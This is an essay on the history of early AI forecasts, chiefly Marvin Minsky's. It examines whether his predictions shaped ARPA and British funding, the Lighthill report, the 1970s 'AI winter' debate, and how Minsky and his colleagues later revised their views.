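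Researchers' vocabulary made the gap harder to notice. Mitchell repeats a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about programmers who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". McDermott suggested calling such a part "G0034" instead and then trying to convince people that it understood something. A neutral name would also have helped readers of *Life*, who learned that Shakey had an "ego", the article's term for the part of the program that started, stopped and coordinated the others.

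Danny Hillis, who later became a computer designer, saw the mood at the AI Lab change. In a recollection that McCorduck recorded and Muehlhauser quotes, he said the field was in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974, so general-purpose intelligence did not seem far off. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, "the problems were looking more difficult". The field had many new principles and powerful methods, but they did not seem to work on larger, more complicated problems.

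This is one person's memory, and a newcomer may have become harder to impress. But it agrees with what Winograd had written about his own program, and it suggests that optimism survived at the laboratory into the *Life* window. A combinatorial explosion would also produce the slowdown Hillis remembered, because the same methods would succeed quickly on small examples and then achieve very little on large ones.

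### Chess and the deadline of 1997

Darrach wrote that Mac Hack, the laboratory's chess program, could already beat some gifted amateurs and that chess programs would probably beat the masters in four or five years. He did not attribute this to Minsky or anyone else.

The program had played its first tournament in Boston on 21 January 1967. CASTAC's *MacHack VI* describes how members of the AI Lab took a teletype to a chess club and connected it by telephone to a room-sized computer across the river. The program lost its first game to a national master in 55 moves. It finished with four losses, one draw and a rating of around 1200, the level of a strong social player. That year was also the deadline for Simon's forecast that a computer would be world chess champion.

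Richard Greenblatt, the program's main author, kept improving it, and within months it achieved a performance rating of 1820. A master has a rating of at least 2200, and under the standard rating formula, a player rated 1820 can expect to score about 10 points in 100 games against an opponent rated 2200. The prediction in *Life* therefore assumed programs would close a large gap by 1975, perhaps because they had just gained 600 points so quickly.

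Chess programs reached master strength in the 1980s, and in May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. That was more than 26 years after the *Life* article and 30 years after Simon's deadline.

Deep Blue's victory came in the last year of the generation that Minsky had allowed in his 1967 textbook, and chess was certainly one compartment of intellect. According to a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which Muehlhauser quotes, some early researchers thought that whoever grasped the essence of great chess would reach the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue refuted this, because it relied heavily on searching enormous numbers of positions with special-purpose hardware and could not read even a simple text. Mitchell notes that people nevertheless hailed it as the first step of an AI revolution. She calls this a fallacy, on the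 same grounds as Dreyfus.

The most successful AI products of the intervening years, expert systems, were narrow too. They applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. One of them, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. That was just after the 15 years that Darrach's unnamed researchers had asked for, but R1 did not have the general intelligence of an average person. Expert systems also failed easily in new situations. According to Mitchell, this was because the specialists relied on common sense that they never thought to turn into rules.

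By the 1990s much of the field had given up on human-level AI, at least in public. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Researchers in machine learning, whose programs found patterns in data, concentrated on specific tasks and often distanced themselves from AI. In 1997 ordinary conversation, common sense and everyday vision were still beyond machines, so Minsky's forecast failed by a wide margin, even allowing for its qualifiers "few" and "substantially".

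### When Minsky died

Machines were much more capable by the time Minsky died in January 2016. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had brought rapid progress in speech recognition, translation, image recognition and games. Such networks could name a cup or a tool in a photograph well enough that they would have impressed the laboratory's summer workers of 1966.

The systems were still brittle. They could reach correct answers by relying on accidental patterns in their training data, and a change to an image too small for a person to notice could make a network misidentify it. Mitchell also cites surveys of AI researchers from 2016 and 2018, in which the median respondent gave an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2060. People who thought machines had already surpassed humans would not have answered this way. On the narrow reading of "our lifetime",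 Minsky's 1961 forecast therefore failed, although it came closer than his 1967 forecast.

### The *Life* tests in 2026

The five tests in *Life* divide roughly into work with words and work with physical objects, and machines have done far better with words.

- **Read Shakespeare.** A language model, a network trained on huge amounts of text, can put a speech from *Hamlet* into modern English and discuss why the prince delays. It passes even the demanding version of this test.
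- **Tell a joke.** Any computer of 1970 could have printed a stored joke, so the test is interesting only if the machine has to make one up to suit the occasion. Current models can do this, though people will disagree about how funny the results are.
- **Play office politics.** A model can guess why a colleague is annoyed, suggest whom to win over, and write the tactful message. A person who plays office politics also has a reputation and a job to lose. Whether a machine passes depends on whether skill with words and tactics is enough.
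- **Grease a car.** A factory robot can apply grease at a point that engineers have chosen for it. An average adult can learn to crawl under an unfamiliar car, find the right places and deal with a stuck fitting. General-purpose robots are still much less dependable at such work than language models are at explaining how to do it.
- **Have a fight.** If this means a quarrel, a language model can manage it. If it means a physical fight, the machine needs balance, quick perception and control of its own strength, and the comparison with an average person is much less favourable.

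This division would have surprised many people in 1970. Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to give computers adult performance on intelligence tests than the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained, in a passage Mitchell quotes, that evolution has had about a billion years to perfect our senses and movements, so we don't notice how difficult they are. Computers learned to understand stories, which once seemed to be another of these effortless skills, before they learned the rest because people have written down so much of what they know, and a network can learn from the text without anyone turning it into rules.

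People still disagree about whether any system in 2026 has the general intelligence of an average human being. Those who think so can point out that a single model now writes, translates, programs, solves mathematical problems and answers questions on almost any subject. It does many of these tasks better than an ordinary adult, and the average person is not an expert in most things either. The argument is strong if the standard is human-level AI, which covers only intellectual tasks.

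Sceptics reply that a list of successes, however long, does not establish general ability. An employee learns a job over months, notices when something has gone wrong, and rarely makes an absurd mistake just after doing something difficult. Mitchell objected in 2021 that tests named after "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" measure only limited versions of those abilities, and that machines can score well by exploiting shortcuts. She was writing about much weaker systems, and the breadth of current ones makes it harder to attribute their performance to shortcuts. But a high score still shows general ability only if the skill carries over to situations the test left out.

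The sceptics have the better case on the definition in *Life*, which includes greasing the car. On the purely intellectual definition, the answer depends largely on how much weight one gives to reliability and learning on the job. The dispute doesn't affect the forecasts for 1978 or 1997. It matters only for the broad reading of "within our lifetime", which would require machines to surpass people, not just equal them.

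## Whether the forecasts shaped funding and the backlash

According to the usual account of the 1970s, the forecasts raised funders' expectations, and their failure led funders to cut support. Each claim needs its own evidence. An agency might have paid for the AI Lab because it believed Minsky's timetable, then cut the money because of a new law. Or it might have funded the work for more modest reasons and still lost patience when the forecasts failed.

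If the backlash began in 1974, the failure of these two forecasts cannot have started it, because neither deadline had passed. People who call the 1970s an AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest in AI, usually date it from 1974 to 1980. At the start of 1974, Minsky's textbook forecast had at least 18 years to run, and the *Life* forecast could still have come true at any time until November 1978. If MIT had disappointed its funders by 1974, it must have been through slow progress or promises with shorter deadlines.

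### What the laboratory promised ARPA

Minsky and Papert sent ARPA at least five proposals in the early 1970s, which the laboratory issued as memos. These proposals are better evidence of what the agency expected than Minsky's textbook, which he did not write for ARPA, or anything in a magazine.

The sums are harder to find, and the contents lists for the December 1970 and June 1973 proposals include no budget. Crevier's history puts ARPA's first grant to Project MAC, in 1963, at $2.2 million and its later support at about $3 million a year. If the AI group received a third of that, as Chiou and colleagues reported, it had about $1 million a year. The magazine *Science* estimated in June 1973 that ARPA spent about $4.5 million a year on AI nationwide and the National Science Foundation another $1.5 million. SIGART (1973) reprinted the article in its August newsletter.

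MIT's proposal of December 1970 is the most revealing, because Minsky and Papert issued it a month after *Life* printed the forecast of three to eight years. They told ARPA that AI did well at puzzles and games, but that on problems involving space, time, economics or people's desires, "today's programs hardly approach the competence of a small child". They wrote that any six-year-old understood more about giving, breaking and explaining than any of their programs did. They included a conversation with Winograd's SHRDLU, but warned that it "cleverly exhibits its virtues in a particular situation" and would go less well if the operator changed the subject.

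An official who read this would not have expected a machine with an average person's intelligence by 1978. If Minsky did expect one, he did not tell his funders here. He may have been more careful than usual because *Life* had just embarrassed him, but the technical plans are cautious as well as the introduction.

The proposal was still ambitious. Minsky and Papert were convinced that a powerful intelligence could find its way in the real world with the equivalent of "less than a million statements" of knowledge. If one person could write and test twenty statements in a working day, or about 5,000 a year, a million would take that person 200 years, or fifty people four years. Minsky and Papert did not do this calculation, and wrote only that the job would take many man-years, like an encyclopedia, and that nobody could reasonably start it without convincing prototypes. But an optimistic reader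 could have concluded that common sense was a large clerical project that ARPA could afford.

In their next proposal, *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972*, Minsky and Papert (1971) reported that their vision system could look at a pile of blocks, take it apart and rebuild it in mirror image. For 1972 they planned to have the system use information from shadows, and to look for ways to connect two microworlds, which nobody had yet done. They also conceded that robotics research had "not been effective enough in stimulating practical developments" in automation. To remedy this, they offered to design a small robotics laboratory that other centres could copy.

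Minsky's *Mini-Robot Proposal to ARPA*, which MIT put online in 2004, includes a forecast about industrial machinery. Minsky wrote that more and more sophisticated automation would become practical "during the next decade", at a rate that depended on how people ran the research. The project received funding, and in January 1973 Minsky and Papert requested more in their *Proposal to Arpa for Continuation of Micro-Automation Development*. They warned that anyone who read the new proposal out of context would not find it very sophisticated, because it mainly concerned the practical side of putting an engineering system together.

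The boldest promises came that June. Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, set out a list of "milestones" and wrote that they would be surprised if any of them took "as much as three years". That gives a deadline of June 1976. They were surest of a machine that could obey an order such as this: there is probably a bad diode on this circuit board, perhaps the third in the row on the left, so check it and replace it if necessary. The machine would have no diagram of the board and no special marks to guide it, and it would have to accept any wording that a human technician would. It therefore needed several abilities that the laboratory's programs lacked:

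- It had to treat "I think" and "probably" as signs of the speaker's uncertainty, and so test the diode before replacing it.
- It had to recognise small, shiny, striped and curved parts, when the existing system could analyse only objects with flat, uniform faces.
- It had to handle those parts with matching delicacy.

Another milestone was a robot that could make a cup of instant coffee. In a fuller plan by a student named Woodham, the robot would find the cups, pot, sugar and cream anywhere on a table, watch the dark edge of the liquid rise as it poured, and stop in time. Minsky and Papert also wanted to extend SHRDLU by explaining the extensions to it in English. They gave all the milestones the same three years, though they admitted that some were much harder than the circuit board.

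There is no known demonstration of the circuit-board repair by June 1976. In 1974, a magazine writer who described the plan reported that MIT expected a broader version, an electronic repairman that could also assemble equipment, "within five years". Either the date had slipped by about three years within a year, or the writer had misunderstood.

Minsky and Papert came closer to promising general intelligence in the same proposal than in the earlier ones. They asked whether building it meant solving tens, hundreds or millions of separate problems. "Speaking informally", they answered that intelligence had fewer subsystems than an Apollo moon mission, and that the laboratory had already considered "a significant fraction of what is necessary". They gave no date. The comparison could have encouraged an official, because the Americans had reached the moon eight years after deciding to go, though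 Apollo cost about $25 billion, more than 5,000 times what ARPA was spending on AI in a year.

ARPA received overconfident promises from the AI Lab, but the ones with deadlines were about circuit boards and coffee. These proposals contain no known forecast of human-level AI by a particular year. The proposals also cannot explain why ARPA began its funding in 1963. By then, the only dated forecast Minsky had made in public was "within our lifetime". His 1967 forecast could at most have helped sustain the funding, and a 1960s proposal that repeated it would be much stronger evidence of this than any of the later proposals.

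### Two memories of exaggeration

Two insiders described the relationship with funders less kindly. In 1982 Winston, who had directed the laboratory for ten years, spoke in *Fortune* magazine of being "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Hans Moravec, a graduate student at Stanford in the 1970s, told Crevier that researchers had promised DARPA far too much and delivered considerably less. He said they then felt they could not promise less in the next proposal than in the first one, "so they promised more".

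Suppose a laboratory offers a robot that will handle ten kinds of object, and after two years it handles three. An honest next offer would be perhaps five, but that looks like a retreat from ten, so the laboratory offers twenty. If the robot then handles five, the laboratory has made real progress. But the gap between promise and result has grown from seven to fifteen, even if everyone has been truthful about what the robot can already do.

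MIT's proposals partly fit the story of a spiral of exaggeration. Between 1970 and 1973, Minsky and Papert's plans moved from toy blocks to electronic components, and from open-ended research to three-year deadlines. However, the two also volunteered weaknesses that researchers caught in such a spiral would be tempted to hide, such as the failure to stimulate practical automation. The deadlines also have another possible explanation. Minsky and Papert wrote in 1973 that their earlier proposals had not given a clear picture of the actual projects or their practical consequences, and that they would now be more concrete. ARPA had probably been asking for this, since Minsky remembered it trying to influence the laboratory's proposals in those years. If so, pressure from ARPA produced some of the overpromising, rather than resulting from it.

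Winston is the better source on MIT, because he had worked there throughout and his admission reflected badly on his own laboratory. Moravec was at another university and gave his account years later. His phrase, a "web of increasing exaggeration", is also suspiciously similar to Winston's description. It may have been a common phrase among AI researchers, in which case the two men were repeating a shared judgment of the period and their accounts are not independent evidence for it.

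Moravec also told Crevier that people at DARPA had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting their "two-million-dollar-a-year contracts" to almost nothing. This is the most direct testimony that anyone lost money over broken promises, but it is hearsay, and Moravec did not name the officials. His figure is possible. Two contracts of that size would have left only half a million dollars of ARPA's $4.5 million annual AI budget for everyone else, but *Science* reported that most of the agency's money went to a few large centres. ARPA cannot have had many such contracts unless it counted some AI work under other headings.

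Even if Moravec remembered correctly, he was talking about what researchers had written in proposals. In these remarks, neither he nor Winston blamed a public forecast of human-level AI.

### A law, a new director and a speech machine

ARPA had other reasons to become stricter. During the Vietnam War, Congress grew worried that the military had too much influence over university research, and it passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required defence research money to serve military needs directly. The historian Thomas Haigh dates the law to 1973 in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), but other accounts give 1969. The earlier date fits better with Minsky's memory of a change in the early 1970s and with the practical turn in MIT's proposal of October 1971. If it is right, Congress acted a year before the *Life* article appeared.

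The law applied the same test to every field that ARPA supported, so the AI Lab would have lost some of its freedom even if its leaders had never made a forecast. It had more freedom to lose than most because, according to Haigh, ARPA had supported groups like it without competitive review or specific deliverables. He quotes Philip Agre, who trained at MIT, as calling the military "a wildly indulgent master".

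The forecasts could plausibly still have mattered in combination with the law. Once officials had to justify each project, they had reason to ask what AI had achieved, and they could compare that with the early promises. But a laboratory that had promised nothing would also have struggled to show that work on nursery rhymes met a military need.

George Heilmeier became DARPA's director in 1975 and pushed AI groups further towards recognisably military problems. In June 1975 Winston, the AI Lab's new director, sent the agency his plans. *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (Winston, 1976) offered large data bases and intelligent terminals, applications of machine vision, basic studies in AI, and a computer designed to run LISP. Basic studies were now one of four headings, whereas in 1970 the search for the principles of intelligence had come first.

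Heilmeier probably reinforced this change, but he cannot have started it, because Minsky and Papert had been offering ARPA practical robotics since 1971, four years before he became its director.

In 1971 ARPA began a five-year programme to build machines that understood speech, hoping for one that could take commands from a pilot. The team at Carnegie Mellon University produced a system that recognised spoken English only if the words came in certain orders. According to an often-repeated account, the agency felt cheated and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. The 1974 date is doubtful, because Carnegie Mellon and others demonstrated finished systems in 1976, when the original five years ended. The amount is also hard to reconcile with the $4.5 million that *Science* reported for all of ARPA's AI work, unless the agency budgeted for speech separately.

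Machine translation is a better-documented case. Researchers had promised a product, and the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a scientific panel to review the field. The panel published a damning report in 1966, and American funding for the subject then dried up. The promise, the review and the cut all came within a few years. Both translation and speech show that AI researchers could lose funding by failing to deliver. In both cases, though, the sponsors were waiting for something they could use, and neither project belonged to the AI Lab.

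### Lighthill and the cut at Edinburgh

In Britain, a funder's review criticised the whole field. In early 1972, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to survey AI. He took two months, but the council held back his report for over a year, until the spring of 1973.

Lighthill divided the field into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as recognising speech or running an industrial process. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and the mind. He was cautiously hopeful about both. Category B, building robots, was supposed to connect them, and Lighthill thought it had failed to do so. He thought useful factory machinery and useful brain research could each continue without a general science of machine intelligence. He also wondered whether the men who built robots were making up for being unable to give birth.

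The Lighthill report is the only funding document of the period in which forecasts of human-level AI are known to play a part. In an often-quoted passage, Lighthill described letters from scientists he called able and respected. They wrote that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might arrive in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. He recommended comparing such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out.

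Lighthill did not name the letter-writers. Since he was reviewing British research, they were more likely to be British than American. I. J. Good's published forecasts for 1984 to 2004 are fairly close to theirs, but that is weak evidence that he was one of them. Neither date matches a forecast attributed to Minsky. The letters hurt AI because Lighthill did not find them credible in 1972, when both dates were still in the future. A forecast can therefore damage its field before its date arrives, if a sceptical reviewer takes it as a sign of poor judgement.

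Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh, the largest in Britain with 50 staff, suffered immediately. *The Times* reported on 1 June 1973 that the council, which had financed Michie since 1963, had failed to renew his main grant. Only money from the Continent was keeping the team together, and Michie described it as living "from hand to mouth". The group had produced a working robot, Freddy, which could take a heap of toy parts tipped onto a table, sort out the ones it needed and assemble a toy in about an hour and a half.

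*Science* attributed the cut partly to Lighthill's criticisms. Haigh argues that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing Michie's money. If so, Lighthill supplied the reasons for a decision that others had largely made. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, explained the commission differently, saying that he could not assemble a dispassionate group of experts. But almost a year before the report came out, the council's own computing panel had recommended spending about £500,000 on machine intelligence and setting up at least one major new centre. The council chose to act on Lighthill's advice despite this favourable recommendation, which makes Haigh's explanation more credible but doesn't prove it.

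The report damaged AI research in Britain, but groups continued at Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Some later accounts wrongly say it ended British AI research completely.

AI researchers replied quickly. Eleven prominent Americans wrote to Flowers that Edinburgh's work was "technically comparable with the leading U.S. projects". Many objected to the three categories, which left out much of the field and included brain research that had little to do with it. Minsky told *Science* that robots were a way to develop theories of intelligence. McCarthy said nobody knew of a mechanism that could see and handle objects as well as animals do, so looking for one was a proper scientific aim. In July he and Michie debated Lighthill for the BBC. McCarthy later wrote that AI researchers had known from the beginning about the combinatorial explosion, one of Lighthill's main objections. SIGART's chairman was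 calmer and called the criticism an excellent opportunity, "though perhaps for the wrong reasons", to examine what the field had achieved.

These replies answer the charge that robots were intellectually worthless, but none defends a timetable. The researchers who spoke to *Science* seem to have found the old timetables embarrassing. The magazine reported that the early "excess optimism" in AI had passed but that people still judged the field by the promises made then, which many researchers thought unfair.

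That sentence is the best contemporary evidence that early forecasts contributed to the backlash. It dates from June 1973, before anyone had a theory of AI winters to support, and reflects what researchers themselves believed. *Science* also reported that ARPA was becoming nervous about basic research, and that American researchers feared budget-cutters would use Lighthill's report against them. But it did not connect ARPA's nervousness with the forecasts or name any official who judged the field by them.

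### A disappointed chess player

The press also had second thoughts. *Computers aren't so smart, after all (1974)* (2023) is an online copy of a magazine article, apparently by Fred Hapgood in the *Atlantic*. The writer had gone to MIT in the late 1960s to play against its chess program. He nearly lost the first game, but then found that the program played badly if he kept the position quiet, and he was bored after about five games.

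He called the "great computer craze" of the late 1950s and the 1960s one of the juvenile embarrassments that every culture has. He said belief in machine intelligence had been "a costly faith" and cited the $20 million that American agencies had spent on translation. He also described the Post Office's attempt to buy a machine that could read addresses. After ten years of well-financed work, the best model cost $800,000 and could handle 5 per cent of the mail.

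AI researchers were a minority of the people the writer blamed. He quoted Simon's 1957 claim that machines would soon handle the whole range of human problems, but most of the people whose predictions he said had failed were public figures who had worried about automation, including the physicist Edward Teller, the anthropologist Margaret Mead and President Kennedy. He thought researchers were partly to blame for letting a misunderstanding continue. When they said that a program reasoned, they meant that it performed one more human activity, but the public took them to mean that the machine had a mind of its own.

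He mentioned Minsky's appearance in *Life*, but only for the remark that the brain is a "meat computer". His article was one of the most disillusioned of the period and discussed exaggerated predictions, but it left out the forecast of three to eight years, whose window had just opened. That forecast is now the quotation used to represent the period. Perhaps he had heard of Minsky's denial, or perhaps he was waiting to see whether the forecast came true.

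The article also shows how quickly optimism could return. After listing the old failures, the writer reported MIT's hopes for its electronic repairman and suggested that programs might handle fairly complicated situations during the 1980s.

### Was there a winter at all?

Haigh rejects the idea that the field as a whole declined in the 1970s. He grants that researchers at the few laboratories with large DARPA contracts probably felt a slowdown. These researchers also gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so histories of the whole field came to reflect their experience. He argues that elsewhere AI was becoming an ordinary academic discipline with students, textbooks and conferences.

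His main evidence is that SIGART's membership roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It grew about 19 per cent a year before the Lighthill report and 23 per cent a year after it. SIGART's parent, the Association for Computing Machinery, grew by less than half over the same nine years, and by the end one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s. Its use had stopped growing in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age.

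Other figures are consistent with his. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977. According to the 1974 article, the number of full-time AI researchers had grown from no more than 20 in 1963 to at least 200. In slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence*, Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, so the leading laboratories' ideas were still spreading even if their budgets had tightened.

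The best answer to Haigh is that he counted people and mentions of a phrase, while the claim about the 1970s was mainly about money. In 1973 an association member could join SIGART for $3 a year, so a student could join out of interest in AI without having a grant to work on it. If ARPA and the National Science Foundation had kept spending the $6 million a year they spent in 1973, the amount per SIGART member would have fallen from about $4,800 to about $1,700 by 1978. Membership could therefore nearly triple while researchers found it harder to get support.

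Haigh's own account of the 1960s strengthens this objection. He repeats a report that ARPA spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. If so, a serious cut at those two laboratories would have greatly reduced the world's spending on AI, however many people were joining societies elsewhere. The cut would also have affected the groups most committed to general intelligence, the subject of the forecasts.

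But nobody has shown how large the cut was. ARPA certainly did not abandon the field. Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Buchanan asked it to continue a Stanford AI project for two years from July 1976 at a cost of $650,000, though their *Proposal to the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (1977) does not show what ARPA paid. The contract number suggests that the agreement dated from 1973, so ARPA seems to have taken the project on just as its support for AI was supposedly collapsing. Japan had begun a large automation programme in 1971, which American researchers cited with envy. *Science* put it at $115 million and the 1974 article at $180 million.

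Haigh is right that "AI winter" is a poor description of a field whose membership was growing by a fifth every year. The term comes from a 1984 panel, where speakers used it to warn of a crash. Haigh's figures do not rule out a real funding squeeze at MIT and Stanford, which Moravec and others remembered.

### What would settle the question

Showing that a forecast affected a budget would require a document in which a funder gives the forecast as a reason for granting or refusing money. A fall in spending after a failed forecast is not enough, because the law, the new director and the disappointing projects all came in the same few years and could also have caused it.

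| Record | What it could show | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA's internal notes on renewing or cutting MIT's contracts | Whether officials relied on a forecast of human-level AI | None that mentions one |
| MIT's proposals from 1963 to 1969 | Whether the laboratory gave ARPA a date before the money became harder to get | None with such a date |
| The AI Lab's income for each year from 1963 to 1980 | Whether there was a cut, how large it was and when it came | A few totals for ARPA and Project MAC, but no yearly series |
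| The Science Research Council's minutes and Lighthill's letters | Who made the forecasts for the 1980s and 2000, and whether the council considered them | Lighthill's description of the letters, without names |

The most important missing evidence is the AI Lab's yearly budgets. If its income fell sharply in 1970 or 1971, the Mansfield Amendment would be the most likely cause, while a fall in 1975 or 1976 would suggest that Heilmeier was responsible. If its income hardly fell, there would be little decline that the forecasts could have caused.

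The mini-robot is the clearest connection between a promise and funding in MIT's own papers. As far as the documents show, an admission of failure followed by a modest plan persuaded ARPA to fund it.

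## How the leaders later revised their views

Minsky and Papert admitted to ARPA in 1971 that their robotics had done too little for industry. Neither man is known to have made a similar admission about human-level AI. Minsky denied having made the forecast quoted in *Life*, and by the early 1980s he had revised his published view to a later or vaguer date. He is not known to have called his 1967 forecast a mistake.

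### From "within a generation" to "a long time"

Around 1981, Minsky told an interviewer that he considered the kind of expertise calculus takes basically easy. He was more impressed by a program that did something childish, because a child has to combine many kinds of knowledge. He still hoped for a machine that could work out how to improve itself, as in his 1966 article, but he now called this his fantasy.

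In the same conversations, Minsky admitted a different mistake. In 1969 he and Papert had published *Perceptrons*, a book that proved what one simple type of neural network could not do. Minsky said that thousands of papers on these networks had appeared before the book and hardly any significant ones in the ten years after it, and he now thought he and Papert had overdone it. Because he could criticise his own past work, his silence about the 1967 forecast is more noticeable.

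Minsky's clearest revision appears in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), an essay defending AI against people who believed that machines would never think. In it, he explained at length why common sense had proved so hard, and pointed out that programs had gained their skills in a strange order. Slagle's program could do college calculus in 1961, but the laboratory did not have a robot that could see and stack children's blocks until around 1970.

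Minsky's explanation was that an expert can often manage with knowledge that is deep but narrow. Slagle's program needed only about a hundred facts, most of them simple rules of algebra. A child who builds a toy house has to know about shapes, space, time, balance and support, and has to combine this knowledge. This undermines the main evidence for the early optimism, because if play is harder than calculus, a program that has mastered calculus shows very little about how close human-level AI is.

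Minsky also lowered his opinion of Bobrow's Student. In 1966 he had credited it with a basic capacity for understanding. Now he wrote that it "used a lot of tricks". Given a problem about Bill's father's uncle, it did not work out who that was, but only detected that the phrase resembled "Bill's father". It had no information connecting "age" and "old" with time. Minsky then asked whether human understanding might also be a collection of tricks, with many more tricks and many more connections between them. He had not given up on machines that understand, but he no longer offered Student as a sign that they were close.

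Minsky wrote that it would be "a long time" before anyone learned enough about common sense to make machines as smart as people. People would eventually have to decide whether to build machines better than themselves, and he was glad to leave that choice to "future generations". Only ten to fifteen years remained on his 1967 forecast that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved by the 1990s, so he evidently no longer believed it. But he did not mention the forecast, and his readers would not have guessed that he had once been convinced of it.

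Other researchers had become cautious earlier. According to Coefficient Giving, few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the field's early over-optimism.

### Minsky's explanation for the delay

In 2001, the year in which Kubrick's film is set, Minsky gave a talk called *It's 2001. Where Is HAL?* According to later writers' summaries, he answered that researchers had neglected common-sense reasoning and pursued commercial uses of fashionable methods instead. He made the same complaint in a *Discover* interview about his book *The Emotion Machine* (2006). Asked whether AI had gone bust in the 1980s after failing to deliver on its early promise, Minsky said that it had not, and that the field "ran out of high-level thinkers". He said everyone was now pushing a single method, such as logic, statistics, neural networks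 or simulated evolution. He wanted a machine that had many ways of thinking and could switch to another when one failed.

Minsky said most about the early expectations in a November 2010 NOVA interview, *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*. The interviewer suggested that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, had expected true artificial intelligence in 10 or 15 years. Minsky corrected the figure to "maybe 30 or 40 years, within a human lifetime" and added, "I still think that could have happened."

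Thirty to forty years after 1956 is 1986 to 1996, close to the 1992 to 1997 implied by his textbook. This recollection fits what he published in the 1960s much better than his remark to Stork about four to four hundred years does, and it is the closest he is known to have come to a retraction. He accepted that he and his colleagues had expected such machines and that the machines had not arrived, but not that the expectation had been unreasonable.

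Minsky blamed a loss of support. He said that almost all his students became professors until the 1970s, and almost none did after that because the universities were full. He calculated that people were living about 15 years longer than in 1950, so few professorships opened up. He also said that the great industrial laboratories had disappeared and that companies would no longer start projects that took ten years to pay off.

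Marvin Minsky had not changed his mind by 2014, when he was 86. The BBVA Foundation's *‘2001’ and artificial intelligence* (2018), based partly on an interview he gave in Madrid that year, reports that he blamed the absence of human-level machines only on "a lack of economic and human resources". On receiving the foundation's award, he again objected to any claim to know of basic differences between human minds and possible machines, repeating the last sentence of his 1982 essay almost word for word.

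Minsky gave this explanation late in life, but he had made a similar argument in 1966, when he blamed the weaknesses of AI programs on shortages of people, time and computer memory. However, he did not make the 1967 forecast conditional on money or jobs, so their disappearance cannot excuse it.

The dates are a stronger objection to Minsky's explanation. He told NOVA that growth stopped around 1980. By then researchers had had 24 of the 30 or 40 years he said they expected to need, so they should have been well past halfway. Yet in his 1982 essay he wrote that they still knew "far too little" to give a program the common sense to understand even the simple problem-solving programs of the day. More professorships might have shortened the wait, but nothing in the essay suggests that they would have supplied the missing ideas by 1996.

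The field had plenty of people overall, but by Minsky's account few worked on the problems he thought important. He told *Discover* that 20,000 or 30,000 people were working on neural networks and another 40,000 or 50,000 on statistical prediction. He knew of only three or four who were studying reasoning by analogy, which he considered essential. Brooks (2018), in *The Origins of “Artificial Intelligence”*, put the total effort spent on AI at a million person-years or more, far above the 3,000 person-years implied by Alan Turing's 1950 guess that sixty programmers could do the job in fifty years.

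He was right that common sense was the main thing missing. The most ambitious attempt to supply it by hand was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s. Lenat estimated that writing down enough everyday knowledge for the program to learn the rest by reading would take about 2,000 person-years. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's sequel to his column on the 1970s, reports that Cyc has grown to 30 million rules without reaching that point. Minsky thought it still lacked the right answers to a small child's questions. A program may have a rule that people don't like getting wet in the rain, for example, but fail to make sense of someone stepping into a shower.

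Minsky's estimate of the size of the job had also grown. In 1970 he and Papert had put it at less than a million statements, but he later told Discover that a person has "maybe 50 million little anecdotes or entries". Although the units are not quite the same, the later figure is at least fifty times larger.

His criticism of other researchers' methods has held up less well. He told NOVA that no machine he had heard of could answer a question that depended on knowing that you can pull something with a string but not push it. Language models now answer such questions easily. They are neural networks, which he had told Discover were too simple to make much progress. Nobody built the machine he proposed, which would have had many ways of thinking, so it might have worked too. But he was wrong to tell NOVA that people who kept improving a single method were "in a sense" wasting their time.

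Minsky also told *Discover* that he thought he could build the machine described in his book in three to five years if he could get five good programmers. Nobody can score this new forecast, because he did not get the programmers and did not say how intelligent the machine would be. But it shows that he was willing to give reporters a short, conditional timetable. If a journalist had left out the condition, the forecast would have been much like the one in *Life*.

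### McCarthy, Papert and Winston

McCarthy was more critical of the field's achievements. In September 1976 he commented on a paper in which Minsky had described the history of AI as steady progress. McCarthy doubted this, because researchers had solved only miniature versions of their problems and had no convincing theory of any of them. He expected they would have to solve the same problems again. He considered this normal for such a difficult science and was not discouraged.

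In written answers from 1984, McCarthy said he could not predict where AI would make the most progress, because it needed new concepts. This is consistent with his estimate of five to 500 years. The 1984 answer counts as a revision only if Moravec was right that McCarthy had set out in 1963 to build an intelligent machine in ten years.

Papert made no well-known later statement judging the early forecasts. He had less to retract than Minsky, since even his long reply to Dreyfus gave no year for human-level AI. His later work was largely about how children learn with computers, and interviewers had many other things to ask him about.

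Winston's 1982 admission of "ever-increasing exaggeration" is the bluntest judgement by anyone who ran the laboratory in its first decades. But he was talking about promises to funders, and he does not seem to have published a date for human-level AI himself. He also did not conclude that the laboratory had chosen the wrong methods. According to Haigh, Winston's 1977 textbook was the most widely adopted early AI textbook and covered only symbolic AI. Haigh was still studying from an updated edition fifteen years later.

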